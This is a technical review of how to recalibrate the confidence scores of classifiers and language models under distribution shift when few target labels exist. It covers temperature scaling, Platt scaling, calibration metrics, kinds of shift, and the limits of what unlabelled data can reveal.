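# Recalibrating classifiers and language models under distribution shift with little target data

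## Calibration, recalibration and the kinds of shift

A classifier sorts inputs into categories. Most classifiers also give each answer a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that people read as the probability that the answer is correct. A classifier is calibrated if, for every confidence level c, a fraction c of the answers given that confidence are correct. For example, about 80 of 100 answers with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Many trained models are poorly calibrated, usually because they are overconfident. The common fix is to leave the model unchanged and adjust its confidence with a recalibration map, a small function fitted to labelled examples after training.

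The source data are the examples used to fit the correction, and the target data are the cases on which the corrected model is used. Simple maps work well when the two are similar. When they differ, which is called distribution shift, the correction may stop helping or even do harm. Labelled target data are also often scarce.

### A property of a model and a distribution

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

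P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1,

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence. The outer probability runs over some distribution of inputs and labels, which the notation makes easy to forget. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Preserving Recalibration under Domain Shift*, spell out the consequence: calibration belongs to the classifier and the distribution together, and a classifier can have it on one distribution and lack it on another.

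A toy case shows how. Suppose a mail filter gives confidence 0.8 to two sorts of message, invoices, on which it is right 95% of the time, and complaints, on which it is right 65% of the time. If the two are equally common, 80% of these answers are right and the filter is calibrated. If complaints become three times as common as invoices, the figure drops to 72.5%, although nothing in the filter has changed. (Multicalibration, which demands calibration within each of many groups, would rule this case out.)

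The definition above covers only the top answer. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, distinguishes this top-label version from two stricter ones. Class-wise calibration requires each class's probabilities to be right separately, and full calibration requires the whole vector of probabilities to be right at once. The stricter versions matter when an unlikely class is the dangerous one, but most published work measures top-label calibration.

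### Where a language model's confidence comes from

The obvious measure of an image classifier's confidence is the probability of its top class, but there are several ways to measure the confidence of a language model, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On a multiple-choice question, one can use the probability of the answer letter, or ask the model whether it can answer correctly and use the probability of the token "Yes", a method called P(True). One can also ask the model to write its confidence as a number, known as the stated confidence. Another method is to sample ten answers and count how many agree. If seven do, the confidence is 0.7, but this requires generating ten full answers.

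These signals can differ widely. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared them with the success rate over 100 sampled answers per question. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on the trivia set TriviaQA, the mean squared error was 0.272 for stated confidence and 0.170 for P(True). Random numbers between 0 and 1 would have scored 0.275. It therefore makes sense to measure calibration separately for each combination of model, dataset and prompt wording, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) does.

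Unlike a deterministic classifier, a language model that samples its answers can get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Yang and colleagues distinguish the probability that a particular answer is right from the probability that the model would answer the question correctly on a new attempt. If the model solves a problem in six out of ten attempts, the ideal confidence for the question is 0.6, while the ideal confidence for any single answer is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

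*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) reports earlier findings that language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, both when predicting the next token and when answering questions. Chain-of-thought reasoning and fine-tuning by reinforcement learning may worsen this calibration.

### Four recalibration maps

A neural network computes a score zₖ, called the logit, for each class k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). With two classes and a single logit, the softmax becomes the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Four recalibration maps recur in the literature.

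| Map | Corrected probability | Numbers to fit | Usual criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | softmax(z / T) | 1 (T) | log loss |
| Platt scaling | σ(a·z + b) | 2 (slope a, offset b) | log loss |
| Histogram binning | share of positive cases in the bin | one per bin | squared error |
| Isotonic regression | a step function that never falls | step heights and boundaries, as many as the data support | squared error |

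Temperature scaling makes the probabilities more even when T is above 1 and sharper when T is below 1. With two classes and T = 2, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81. The ranking of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro show that you can get the same result without the logits by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one.

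To fit T, one takes labelled examples that the model did not train on and picks the T with the lowest log loss,

log loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ log(probability given to the true class of case i).

Mattei and Loureiro prove that this problem is convex in 1/T and has a single minimum, provided the model gets at least one example wrong. If it gets none wrong, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the recalibrated model becomes certain of every prediction. This is a practical concern with small samples. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes a training tool that refits its temperatures on as few as 14 items. A model with 90% accuracy has a 23% chance of getting 14 independent items all right. Two simple safeguards are forbidding T below 1 and regularising the fit slightly.

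Luo and colleagues choose T so that average confidence equals accuracy, instead of minimising log loss. This condition is weaker than calibration, but it needs only two averages from the data. In their experiments, choosing T this way worked about as well as minimising calibration error directly.

Platt scaling's offset lets it correct overconfidence that temperature scaling cannot. Dividing a logit by T cannot change its sign, so in a two-outcome problem (answer right or wrong) no temperature can move a confidence from above one half to below it. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) reports this problem with Gemma3-1B, which stated high confidence on a set of school science questions but got only 25.5% right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.687 before correction, 0.262 after temperature scaling and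 0.030 after Platt scaling.

More parameters can also make calibration worse. Matrix scaling, a generalisation of Platt scaling to many classes, fits a full matrix and a vector of offsets, which for 100 classes means 10,100 numbers. When Guo and colleagues fitted it on 5,000 images for a 110-layer network, the calibration error rose from 16.5% to 25.5%, while temperature scaling on the same images reduced the original error to 1.3%. Histogram binning and isotonic regression can fit curves that no single temperature matches, but they need more data than temperature scaling. With several classes, one also has to fit them to each class separately and renormalise, which can change the predicted class. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) found that smooth maps outperform binning in nearly 2,000 experiments on tables and images.

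Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the fitting data and the test data come from the same distribution. This assumption matters because the best temperature can differ greatly between datasets. For Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, Shen found a best temperature of 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions.

### Measuring calibration, and mismeasuring it

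The most common metric is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the cases into bins by confidence, often 10 or 15 of equal width, and computes

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracy in bin m − mean confidence in bin m|,

where nₘ is the number of cases in bin m. The Brier score avoids bins. For a two-outcome problem it is

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

with yᵢ equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if not; for several classes one adds up the squares over the classes. The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper, meaning that the expected loss is lowest for the true probabilities and for nothing else. ECE lacks this property, as *JUCAL* (2026) points out, and a trivial trick exploits the gap. Take a classifier that is right 85% of the time and attach 0.85 to every answer. Its ECE is zero, yet the confidence no longer helps anyone tell a safe answer from a doubtful one.

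Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried this on a widely used image model. They replaced every confidence with the accuracy on 10,000 calibration images and tested on 40,000 others:

| Treatment | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.14% | 0.0942 | 0.6535 | 0.2273 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 0.0259 | 0.5683 | 0.2195 |
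| Constant confidence | 85.14% | 0.0018 | 1.4466 | 0.2751 |

The useless constant treatment looks clearly best on ECE and accuracy alone, but log loss and the Brier score both show that it is poor. Some of the jump in log loss comes from the incidental choice to spread the remaining probability evenly over the other 999 classes, which gives the true class a probability of about 0.00015 whenever the top answer is wrong.

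ECE also tends to overstate calibration error on small samples. Within each bin, accuracy differs from confidence partly by chance, and because the formula takes absolute values, these differences cannot cancel across bins. With 200 cases spread evenly over 15 bins, each bin holds about 13. If a bin's true accuracy is 0.8, its observed accuracy has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model with samples of that size and found that binned ECE was systematically large. The bias also distorts the choice between recalibration maps. Choosing by the usual ECE gave the same recalibration method as choosing by their best estimate of the true error for only three of ten image models.

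*The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured the ECE of a language model, DeepSeek-8B, on repeated subsets of one dataset. With 50 cases, the mean was 0.263 and the standard deviation 0.038; with 500 cases, they were 0.240 and 0.008. A claimed improvement of 0.02 or 0.03 on 50 target labels is therefore well within the noise.

Proper losses mix calibration with the ability to tell cases apart, so a perfectly calibrated model still has a Brier score above zero unless its predictions are certain and right. This matters less when comparing corrections to the same model, because the comparison depends on the change in loss. Reporting ECE together with a proper loss is the safest practice.

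### Three kinds of shift

Here, x is an input, y is its label, and p(y | x) is the probability of a label given an input. For example, a company might run a classifier over its support inbox to separate fault reports from account questions.

Under covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. For example, short, misspelt messages become common after the company launches a phone app, but any given message is as likely as before to be a fault report. An input's importance weight is its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the source distribution.

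Under label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x | y), does not. For example, after a service outage, fault reports might rise from 10% to 60% of the mail, while people still describe faults in the same words. The right confidence for a given message changes anyway. If "I can't log in" was a fault report half the time before the outage, Bayes' rule implies that it is a fault report 93% of the time afterward.

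Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), as when the company starts counting failed payments as faults instead of account questions. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a medical example in which radiologists after 2020 might label a pattern in chest X-rays as COVID-19 when they would earlier have labelled it as bacterial pneumonia.

As a rule of thumb, the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, recommends assuming covariate shift when the input causes the label, and label shift when the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. Real changes often combine kinds of shift. An outage, for example, changes the class frequencies but may also bring in customers who never wrote before.

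Some assumption is unavoidable. The same chapter gives the example of a world where cats are called "dogs" and dogs are called "cats", but the pictures stay the same. Unlabelled pictures could never reveal the swap. This is why *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind and predicts that any remedy will involve a later phase of learning, possibly from new labelled examples.

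The options for recalibration therefore depend on which target labels are available. There may be none, only target inputs and the model's outputs on them. There may be a few, from a dozen to a few hundred, because someone paid for them or checked a sample. Or labels may arrive in a delayed stream, after the model has had to answer, as when a support agent closes a ticket the following week.

### The recovered share

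Papers on these methods report different metrics on different data, so a raw "ECE fell by 0.05" says little. A rough common yardstick is the recovered share:

recovered share = (raw error − error after the method) / (raw error − oracle error).

The oracle is a correction fitted with plentiful target labels or true target quantities, and it represents the best result one could hope for. A share of 1 means the method matched the oracle, 0 means it gained nothing, and a negative share means it did worse than leaving the scores unchanged. The harm rate is the proportion of source-to-target transfers in which the share is negative.

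For example, in Shen's results for Gemma3-1B, temperature scaling recovers (0.687 − 0.262) / (0.687 − 0.030) = 0.65 of the possible improvement when Platt scaling is the oracle. If the oracle were the best temperature instead, temperature scaling would score 1.00. The Platt figure is itself an imperfect reference because it is based on 200 labelled questions.

In theory, using the best possible recalibration map of any shape as the oracle would resolve the ambiguity. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for a proper loss, the calibration error equals the model's loss minus the loss after applying that map, so the denominator would be the calibration error itself. In practice, many oracles are the best map in one family, and Yang and colleagues use the word to mean a confidence equal to the model's true success rate on each question, which a map applied to a weak signal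 cannot reach.

The choice of metric can affect the share recovered even more than the choice of oracle. In Chidambaram and Ge's experiment, with temperature scaling as the reference, the constant confidence recovers a share of 1.35 of the improvement when measured by ECE and −9.3 when measured by log loss. Shares also become meaningless when the raw error is close to the oracle's, because the denominator is near zero. If two papers used similar oracles and the same metric, a gap as large as 0.9 versus 0.3 probably reflects a real difference, but one as small as 0.7 versus 0.6 usually doesn't.

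## Why a temperature fitted on source data fails after shift

Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, and 80% of its answers on the source data are right. Temperature scaling divides the logit of the confidence, logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)), so the temperature that corrects the source error is

T = logit(0.9) / logit(0.8) = 2.197 / 1.386 ≈ 1.58.

With this T, the reported confidence is 0.8 and the model is calibrated on the source data. Suppose the data then shift, and accuracy changes but the raw confidence stays at 0.9. In the table below, "error" is the gap between confidence and accuracy. The recovered share is measured against an oracle that uses the best temperature for the target.

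| Target accuracy | Raw error | Error with source T | Best T for the target | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −2.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.58 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 5.4 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | none (error stays above 0.1) | 0.25 |

The source temperature lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.8, whatever the target accuracy. If target accuracy is 0.6, this removes only a third of the calibration error. If it is 0.4, no temperature can correct the confidence, because scaling cannot move it from above one half to below it. If target accuracy exceeds 0.85, the midpoint between the raw and corrected confidence, the correction increases the error.

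If a model is underconfident on source data, temperature scaling can make its calibration worse after shift. If the raw confidence is 0.8 and source accuracy is 0.9, the fitted T is 0.63, which raises the confidence to 0.9. If accuracy then falls to 0.8, the raw confidence would have been exactly right, but the scaled confidence is 0.1 too high.

### Accuracy falls and confidence does not keep up

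The example assumes that confidence stays the same when accuracy drops. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, derives a similar result for graph neural networks, which classify an item partly by averaging the features of the items linked to it. In a simplified model with two classes, a network calibrated on the source has confidence σ(t), but its accuracy on the target is σ(κt). The number κ depends on how noisy the features are and how often links join items of the same class. When κ is below 1, the network is overconfident, and a temperature of 1/κ corrects it.

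Suppose the share of same-class links falls from 90% to 70%, and each class's average lies one standard deviation of noise from the midpoint between the classes. Bahi's formulas then imply a κ of about 0.37 and a needed temperature of about 2.7. Averaging now mixes the classes more and brings items closer to the boundary, which lowers the network's confidence, but not by enough, because its weights still suit the cleaner source graph. A single temperature can correct this as long as the shift affects all items alike, but the source temperature has the wrong value. On five real graphs, a single temperature fitted with target labels restored calibration.

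The confidence that small language models state varies even less with their accuracy. Shen asked eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to state their confidence on ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and TruthfulQA. Median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for all 22 combinations of model and task, while accuracy ranged from 22.4% to 91.8%. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy was higher, and so closer to their stated confidence, which hardly changed with model size.

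### From the 2019 corruption tests to newer models

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. They trained networks on images, newsgroup posts and online ads, fitted a temperature on unshifted validation data, and measured calibration on increasingly damaged inputs. They distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. In the ad-click data from Criteo, they replaced categorical features with random tokens at increasing rates.

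Temperature scaling gave low ECE on clean and slightly shifted images, but ECE rose significantly as the distortion grew. These are the quartiles of ECE across the shifted versions of each dataset:

| Data | Treatment | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10 | temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| ImageNet | none | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
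| ImageNet | temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Criteo | none | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Criteo | temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.149 |

The ImageNet results resemble the worked example. Temperature scaling lowers the lower quartile of ECE by 0.026, the median by 0.030 and the upper quartile by 0.035. This reduction is nearly constant while the error grows, so the share of the error removed falls from 46% to 21%. The comparison is rough, because the quartiles for the two treatments may come from different distortions. On Criteo, temperature scaling made calibration worse throughout, as a temperature below 1 would for an overconfident model. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks worked better on the images, with a median ECE of 0.032 on ImageNet, but it takes ten times as much computation.

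Some newer image models are underconfident on clean images. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this in ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA when it compared them with three older networks on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it. Shift usually lowers accuracy relative to confidence, so it moved the newer networks towards calibration, and their ECE fell as the corruption got worse.

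A temperature fitted on clean images disrupts this lucky cancellation. For ConvNeXt, it cut ECE on clean ImageNet from 0.094 to 0.016 and still helped on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set. But on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, ConvNeXt was better calibrated without it. For EVA, temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.018 at the fourth of five corruption levels and by 0.034 at the fifth. The cancellation also seems to depend on more than the architecture. After fine-tuning on skin images, ConvNeXt and BEiT returned to the usual pattern, in which calibration worsens as accuracy falls. Hekler and colleagues suspect that the robustness on ImageNet came from extensive pretraining on similar pictures.

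Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested more realistic shifts, such as new scanners, hospitals and camera locations. Across 420 models and eight tasks, classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both source and target data. However, methods that improved calibration on the target often worsened it on the source. The worked example shows how this can happen. A temperature of 5.4 suits the target, where accuracy is 60%, but it would also give the source answers a confidence of 60%, although 80% of them are right.

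In two papers from 2026, source temperatures also failed to improve calibration reliably after shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested classifiers of satellite images after adding artificial cloud. At an intermediate cloud level, a temperature fitted on clear images raised average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for models pretrained on satellite data and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose models. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), temperatures fitted on one collection of chest X-rays, CheXpert, did not consistently improve ECE on another, MIMIC-CXR. They also raised confidence on wrong diagnoses, which ECE alone would not have shown. A temperature below 1 always does this because it makes all predictions more extreme, right or wrong.

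### The best temperature depends on the task, the model and the labels

The examples so far kept the task fixed, but language models usually face many tasks, and the best temperature can differ greatly between them. For Qwen2.5-7B, as noted earlier, the best T was 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. For Gemma3-4B, the two values were 3.24 and 57.8. Using Qwen's science temperature on TruthfulQA would leave the ECE near its raw value of 0.211, while the right temperature lowers it to 0.080. Using its TruthfulQA temperature on the science questions would make the model badly underconfident. A stated confidence of 0.95 would fall to 0.58, although the model answers 87.9% of the science questions correctly.

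Shen also tested how widely one temperature can be shared, using the 14 combinations of model and task where temperature scaling was workable. Raw ECE averages 0.224 across these combinations.

| Temperature fitted for | Mean ECE | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| all models and tasks together | 0.157 | 0.44 |
| each task | 0.155 | 0.45 |
| each combination of model and task | 0.072 | 1 (oracle) |

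Knowing the task alone gained almost nothing. Shen concludes that knowing the model halves the error, but the design doesn't quite show this, because it has no row for one temperature per model shared across both tasks. The safe reading is that one needs a separate fit for each combination. (Decision thresholds transferred badly too.)

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more directly in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*. They fitted temperatures on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, and used them on multiple-choice exam questions. For the oracle, they fitted temperatures on the exam questions themselves.

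| Model | Raw ECE | With Alpaca T | With exam T | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 | −0.47 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 | −1.30 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 | 0.22 |

The temperature fitted on source data made calibration worse for two of the four models. Of the other two, one improved modestly and the other improved nearly as much as it did with the oracle temperature. Vicuna's share of the oracle's improvement makes its result look worse than it is, because the model had little calibration error to remove. The two kinds of fit were also evaluated on test sets of different sizes, so only large differences between them are informative. Still, someone who had checked only OLMo would have drawn the wrong conclusion about Llama.

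The best temperature depends on what counts as the right answer, even when the inputs stay the same. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) used images and sentence pairs that dozens of people had labelled, and compared a temperature fitted on single labels with one fitted on the full spread of human answers. The temperature fitted on the full spread was 1.26 to 3.48 times as high across the nine settings, with the larger ratios in language, where people disagreed more. A system whose temperature is fitted on one annotator's labels is therefore likely to be overconfident when judged against a panel.

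### What one parameter cannot fix

The bottom row of the worked example is a case of a general result that Shen proves. Suppose every raw confidence is above one half and accuracy is below one half. Then, for every temperature,

ECE > 1/2 − accuracy.

No temperature can lower a confidence below one half, so the average corrected confidence also stays above one half. The ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, because binning the cases can only stop errors of opposite sign from cancelling.

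In eight of Shen's 22 combinations, the search reached its upper limit of T = 100, and the remaining error was close to this floor. For example, Qwen2.5-0.5B got 22.4% of TruthfulQA right, which puts the floor at 0.276, and its ECE after scaling was 0.283. Shen describes all eight as within one percentage point of the floor, but based on the accuracies reported in the paper, five are and the other three are 1.5 to 3 points above it. The cap on T may explain part of the difference, because T = 100 lowers a confidence of 0.99 only to 0.511.

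Shen fitted and tested each of these temperatures on the same task, so shift did not cause these failures. But it can easily cause the same kind of failure. Llama3.2-3B got 63.5% of the science questions right, and a temperature can match its average confidence to that accuracy. It got 41.6% of TruthfulQA right, which no temperature can match. Platt scaling adds the offset that temperature scaling lacks, and when fitted on TruthfulQA it reduced the model's ECE to 0.036, against 0.089 for the best temperature. But the offset has to come from target data, because source data on which the model is mostly right don't indicate how large it should be.

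The barrier at one half applies when each answer comes with only a single number, such as a stated confidence. A classifier that outputs probabilities for K classes has a lower barrier, because a high temperature pushes the top probability towards 1/K. With ten classes, a high enough temperature can therefore bring the average confidence down to 0.4, and the barrier matters only if the model does worse than chance.

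One temperature also fails when different groups of cases need opposite corrections. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) studied Laya, a model that reads a text and picks from a list of options. Its confidence was 0.22 too high on questions with twelve options, which needed a temperature of 4.20, and 0.05 too low on questions with three to five options, which needed 0.75. The best single temperature, 2.43, raised the overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173, while a separate temperature for each group lowered it to 0.039. A pooled figure can also hide errors in individual domains, as *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) found for corrupted ImageNet pictures.

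### More flexible maps can fit the source too closely

If one parameter is too few, an obvious fix is to add more. Khan and Misri compared four maps, fitting each separately for every group of questions. The errors below are ECEs averaged over the groups. Before recalibration, the average was 0.143.

| Map | ECE on the items used for fitting | ECE on held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.074 | 0.078 |
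| Platt scaling | 0.035 | 0.046 |
| Histogram binning | 0.000 | 0.076 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.000 | 0.074 |

Histogram binning and isotonic regression looked perfectly calibrated on the items used to fit them, but on new items they were no better than temperature scaling. The test included no deliberate shift, so their worse calibration on new items is ordinary overfitting. Platt scaling did best, which is consistent with the argument for an offset.

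Any remaining advantage of flexible maps over temperature scaling tends to shrink under shift. Hekler and colleagues found that isotonic regression and smooth spline curves beat temperature scaling for all six networks on clean ImageNet. The gap narrowed as the corruption became more severe, and at the highest severity temperature scaling did better for one of the older networks. A flexible map fitted on source data also doesn't correct for a drop in accuracy. In the worked example, histogram binning would replace a confidence of 0.9 with the source accuracy of 0.8. At a target accuracy of 0.6, its error would be 0.2, the same as with the source temperature.

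### When a source-fitted map is good enough

A source-fitted map can still be worth having. Khan and Misri damaged the texts of four test sets in six ways, including typos, truncation and capital letters, and applied a histogram map fitted on the clean versions. Capital letters did the most harm, cutting Laya's accuracy from 68% to 50%. The results for that condition, including those for a fine-tuned version called Maya-v1, were:

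| Model | Raw ECE | With clean-text map | With map refitted on damaged text | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 0.260 | 0.169 | 0.116 | 0.63 |
| Maya-v1 | 0.202 | 0.160 | 0.091 | 0.38 |

The old map achieved 63% of what refitting would have for one model and 38% for the other. These figures are probably somewhat high, because the clean and damaged texts were versions of the same items, so the map had already been fitted to their labels, and because all the items were synthetic.

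The same authors ran a harder test on new content. They fitted Laya's temperatures on six of their seven test sets and applied them to the seventh, repeating this for each set. The average ECE over question groups fell from 0.143 to 0.099, compared with 0.073 when fitting and test items came from the same sets. The recovered share was again 0.63, but calibration got worse on two of the seven sets. In a repeat with 33 versions of the model, the temperatures helped 21, compared with 31 when the sets were mixed.

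Yu and colleagues report a similar partial success with microscope images of cells. They fitted one temperature on four experimental batches and tested it on fourteen new ones. Across three networks, ECE fell from 20.7–26.2% to 11.8–13.8%. This is a large improvement, but the scores are still too inaccurate to read as probabilities.

These results and the worked example suggest some practical rules. A source-fitted temperature above 1 is usually worth keeping if the task, model and label meanings are unchanged and the main worry is that accuracy has dropped. It will correct too little, but in the right direction. A temperature below 1 is riskier, because a drop in accuracy may already have cancelled the underconfidence that the temperature was meant to fix. Leaving the scores alone (T = 1) is safer unless there is evidence that accuracy has held up. For a new task or model, the old temperature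 is little better than a guess.

Whether the remaining error is acceptable depends on how far accuracy has moved. If an average gap of 0.05 is tolerable, the source temperature in the worked example is good enough for target accuracies between 0.75 and 0.85. You can't tell from accuracy alone which kind of shift has occurred, which is why *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), an audit of language models used as judges, tests covariate shift and label shift as separate hypotheses. Average confidence can also match accuracy in a miscalibrated model, because errors at high and low confidence can cancel. But a large gap between average confidence and accuracy on the target is enough reason to refit.

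## What unlabelled target data can and cannot reveal

Even without target labels, there are usually plenty of target inputs and the model's answers and confidences on them. These unlabelled data can show that the inputs have changed, but no amount of them can reveal the right confidence without an assumption about the shift.

### Two targets that look the same

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this with a very small example. The paper is about language models that judge other models' answers, but its argument applies to any classifier.

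1. A correction procedure sees labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and nothing else.
2. Nothing restricts how the chance of a correct answer may change between source and target.
3. Suppose all target cases have the same input and the same raw confidence. In world A, 1/4 of the answers are correct, and in world B, 3/4 are.
4. The procedure sees the same data in both worlds, so it returns the same corrected confidence q.
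5. Its calibration error is |q − 1/4| in A and |q − 3/4| in B. These add up to at least 1/2, so one of them is at least 1/4.

The best compromise, q = 1/2, is wrong by 1/4 in both worlds. If no answers were correct in A and all were correct in B, the same argument would give a bound of 1/2. More target inputs wouldn't help, because they would look the same in both worlds. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about methods that output a set of plausible labels instead of a confidence.

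We can avoid this conclusion by giving up premise 2. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy can be identified only if the assumptions, the source distribution and the target inputs together determine the target p(y | x). Assuming covariate shift meets this condition wherever the source data cover the target inputs. Assuming label shift also meets it, but the two assumptions can give different answers from the same data.

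Suppose a filter labels a message a fault report if it contains the word "error" and an account question otherwise. In the source data, half the messages are fault reports, and the word appears in 90% of fault reports and 30% of account questions. In the target data, 84% of messages contain the word, up from 60% in the source.

| | Source | Target under covariate shift | Target under label shift |
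|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with "error" | 60% | 84% | 84% |
| Fault reports | 50% | 65% | 90% |
| Right confidence with "error" | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Right confidence without "error" | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.44 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 77% | 88% |

The unlabelled data are the same in the last two columns. The source confidences are still exactly right under covariate shift, but their ECE is 0.25 under label shift.

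Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an assumption. Under label shift, the share of messages containing "error" must lie between 30% and 90%, so a share of 95% would rule out label shift. Covariate shift is harder to rule out because it allows any change in the inputs. One can only check whether the source data cover the target inputs.

### What each family of methods assumes

Every correction without target labels therefore relies on an assumption that the unlabelled data cannot confirm. Methods that use target labels avoid the impossibility result, but they still need the labelled cases to resemble the rest of the target data.

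| Approach | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Covariate shift, source data that cover the target inputs, and accurate weights |
| Class-frequency correction | Label shift, and no classes that are new to the target |
| Stand-in calibration sets | At each confidence, the model is right about as often on the stand-in cases as on the target |
| Language models' own signals | Another signal, such as agreement between sampled answers, still tracks correctness |
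| Learning from many domains | The new domain resembles earlier, labelled ones |
| Multicalibration | Covariate shift, and groups rich enough to describe how the inputs changed |
| A few labels, or late ones | The labelled cases represent the cases still to come |

### An audit of language models as judges

Afrin and Shihab tested recalibration across tasks, which gives some evidence of how much such assumptions matter in practice. They used thirteen judges: eight open models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, four more with 7 to 9 billion, and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and gave a number between 0 and 1 as the probability that the candidate was correct.

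The questions came from eight domains, including mathematics, code, summarisation and reading comprehension. Each transfer fits a map on one domain and applies it to another, which gives 8 × 7 = 56 transfers per judge for each generator whose answers it scored. The eight main judges scored answers from two small generators, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, which makes 896 transfers. The other five judges scored only Qwen's answers and add 280, for a total of 1,176.

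Each domain has only 40 items. Of these, 24 are used to fit the map when the domain is the source and to test it when the domain is the target. The other 16 supply separate labels for measuring accuracy. With only 24 test items, each transfer's result is noisy, and the transfers overlap heavily because they reuse the same judges and items. The confidence intervals were therefore computed by resampling whole judges and domains.

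Some labels are also unreliable. Unit tests determined whether code was correct, but summaries were labelled by word overlap with a reference, and a small language model labelled the borderline cases, which made up 65% of the items.

### The accuracy gap as a warning sign

A common rule of thumb is to distrust a transferred correction if accuracy differs a lot between source and target. For a judge, "accuracy" here means the share of candidate answers that are correct. Measuring that share on the target requires labelled cases, but only enough to estimate an average.

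The gap does carry some information. As noted earlier, the calibration error is at least the difference between average confidence and accuracy. It follows that

target calibration error ≥ accuracy gap − change in average score − source error,

where the scores are the corrected ones and the source error is the difference between average score and accuracy on the source. Suppose 80% of source answers are correct and the average score is 0.8. On the target, 50% are correct and the average score is 0.7. The calibration error is then at least 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If the average score had also fallen to 0.5, the bound would be zero.

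We cannot tell from a bound of zero whether the map works. In Afrin and Shihab's counterexample, a judge gives half the answers a score of 1/4 and the other half 3/4, and these scores are calibrated on the source. Target A behaves like the source. In target B, answers scored 1/4 are correct 3/4 of the time, and answers scored 3/4 are correct 1/4 of the time. Accuracy is 1/2 on the source and both targets, so the accuracy gap is zero for both targets, but the calibration error is 0 in A and 1/2 in B.

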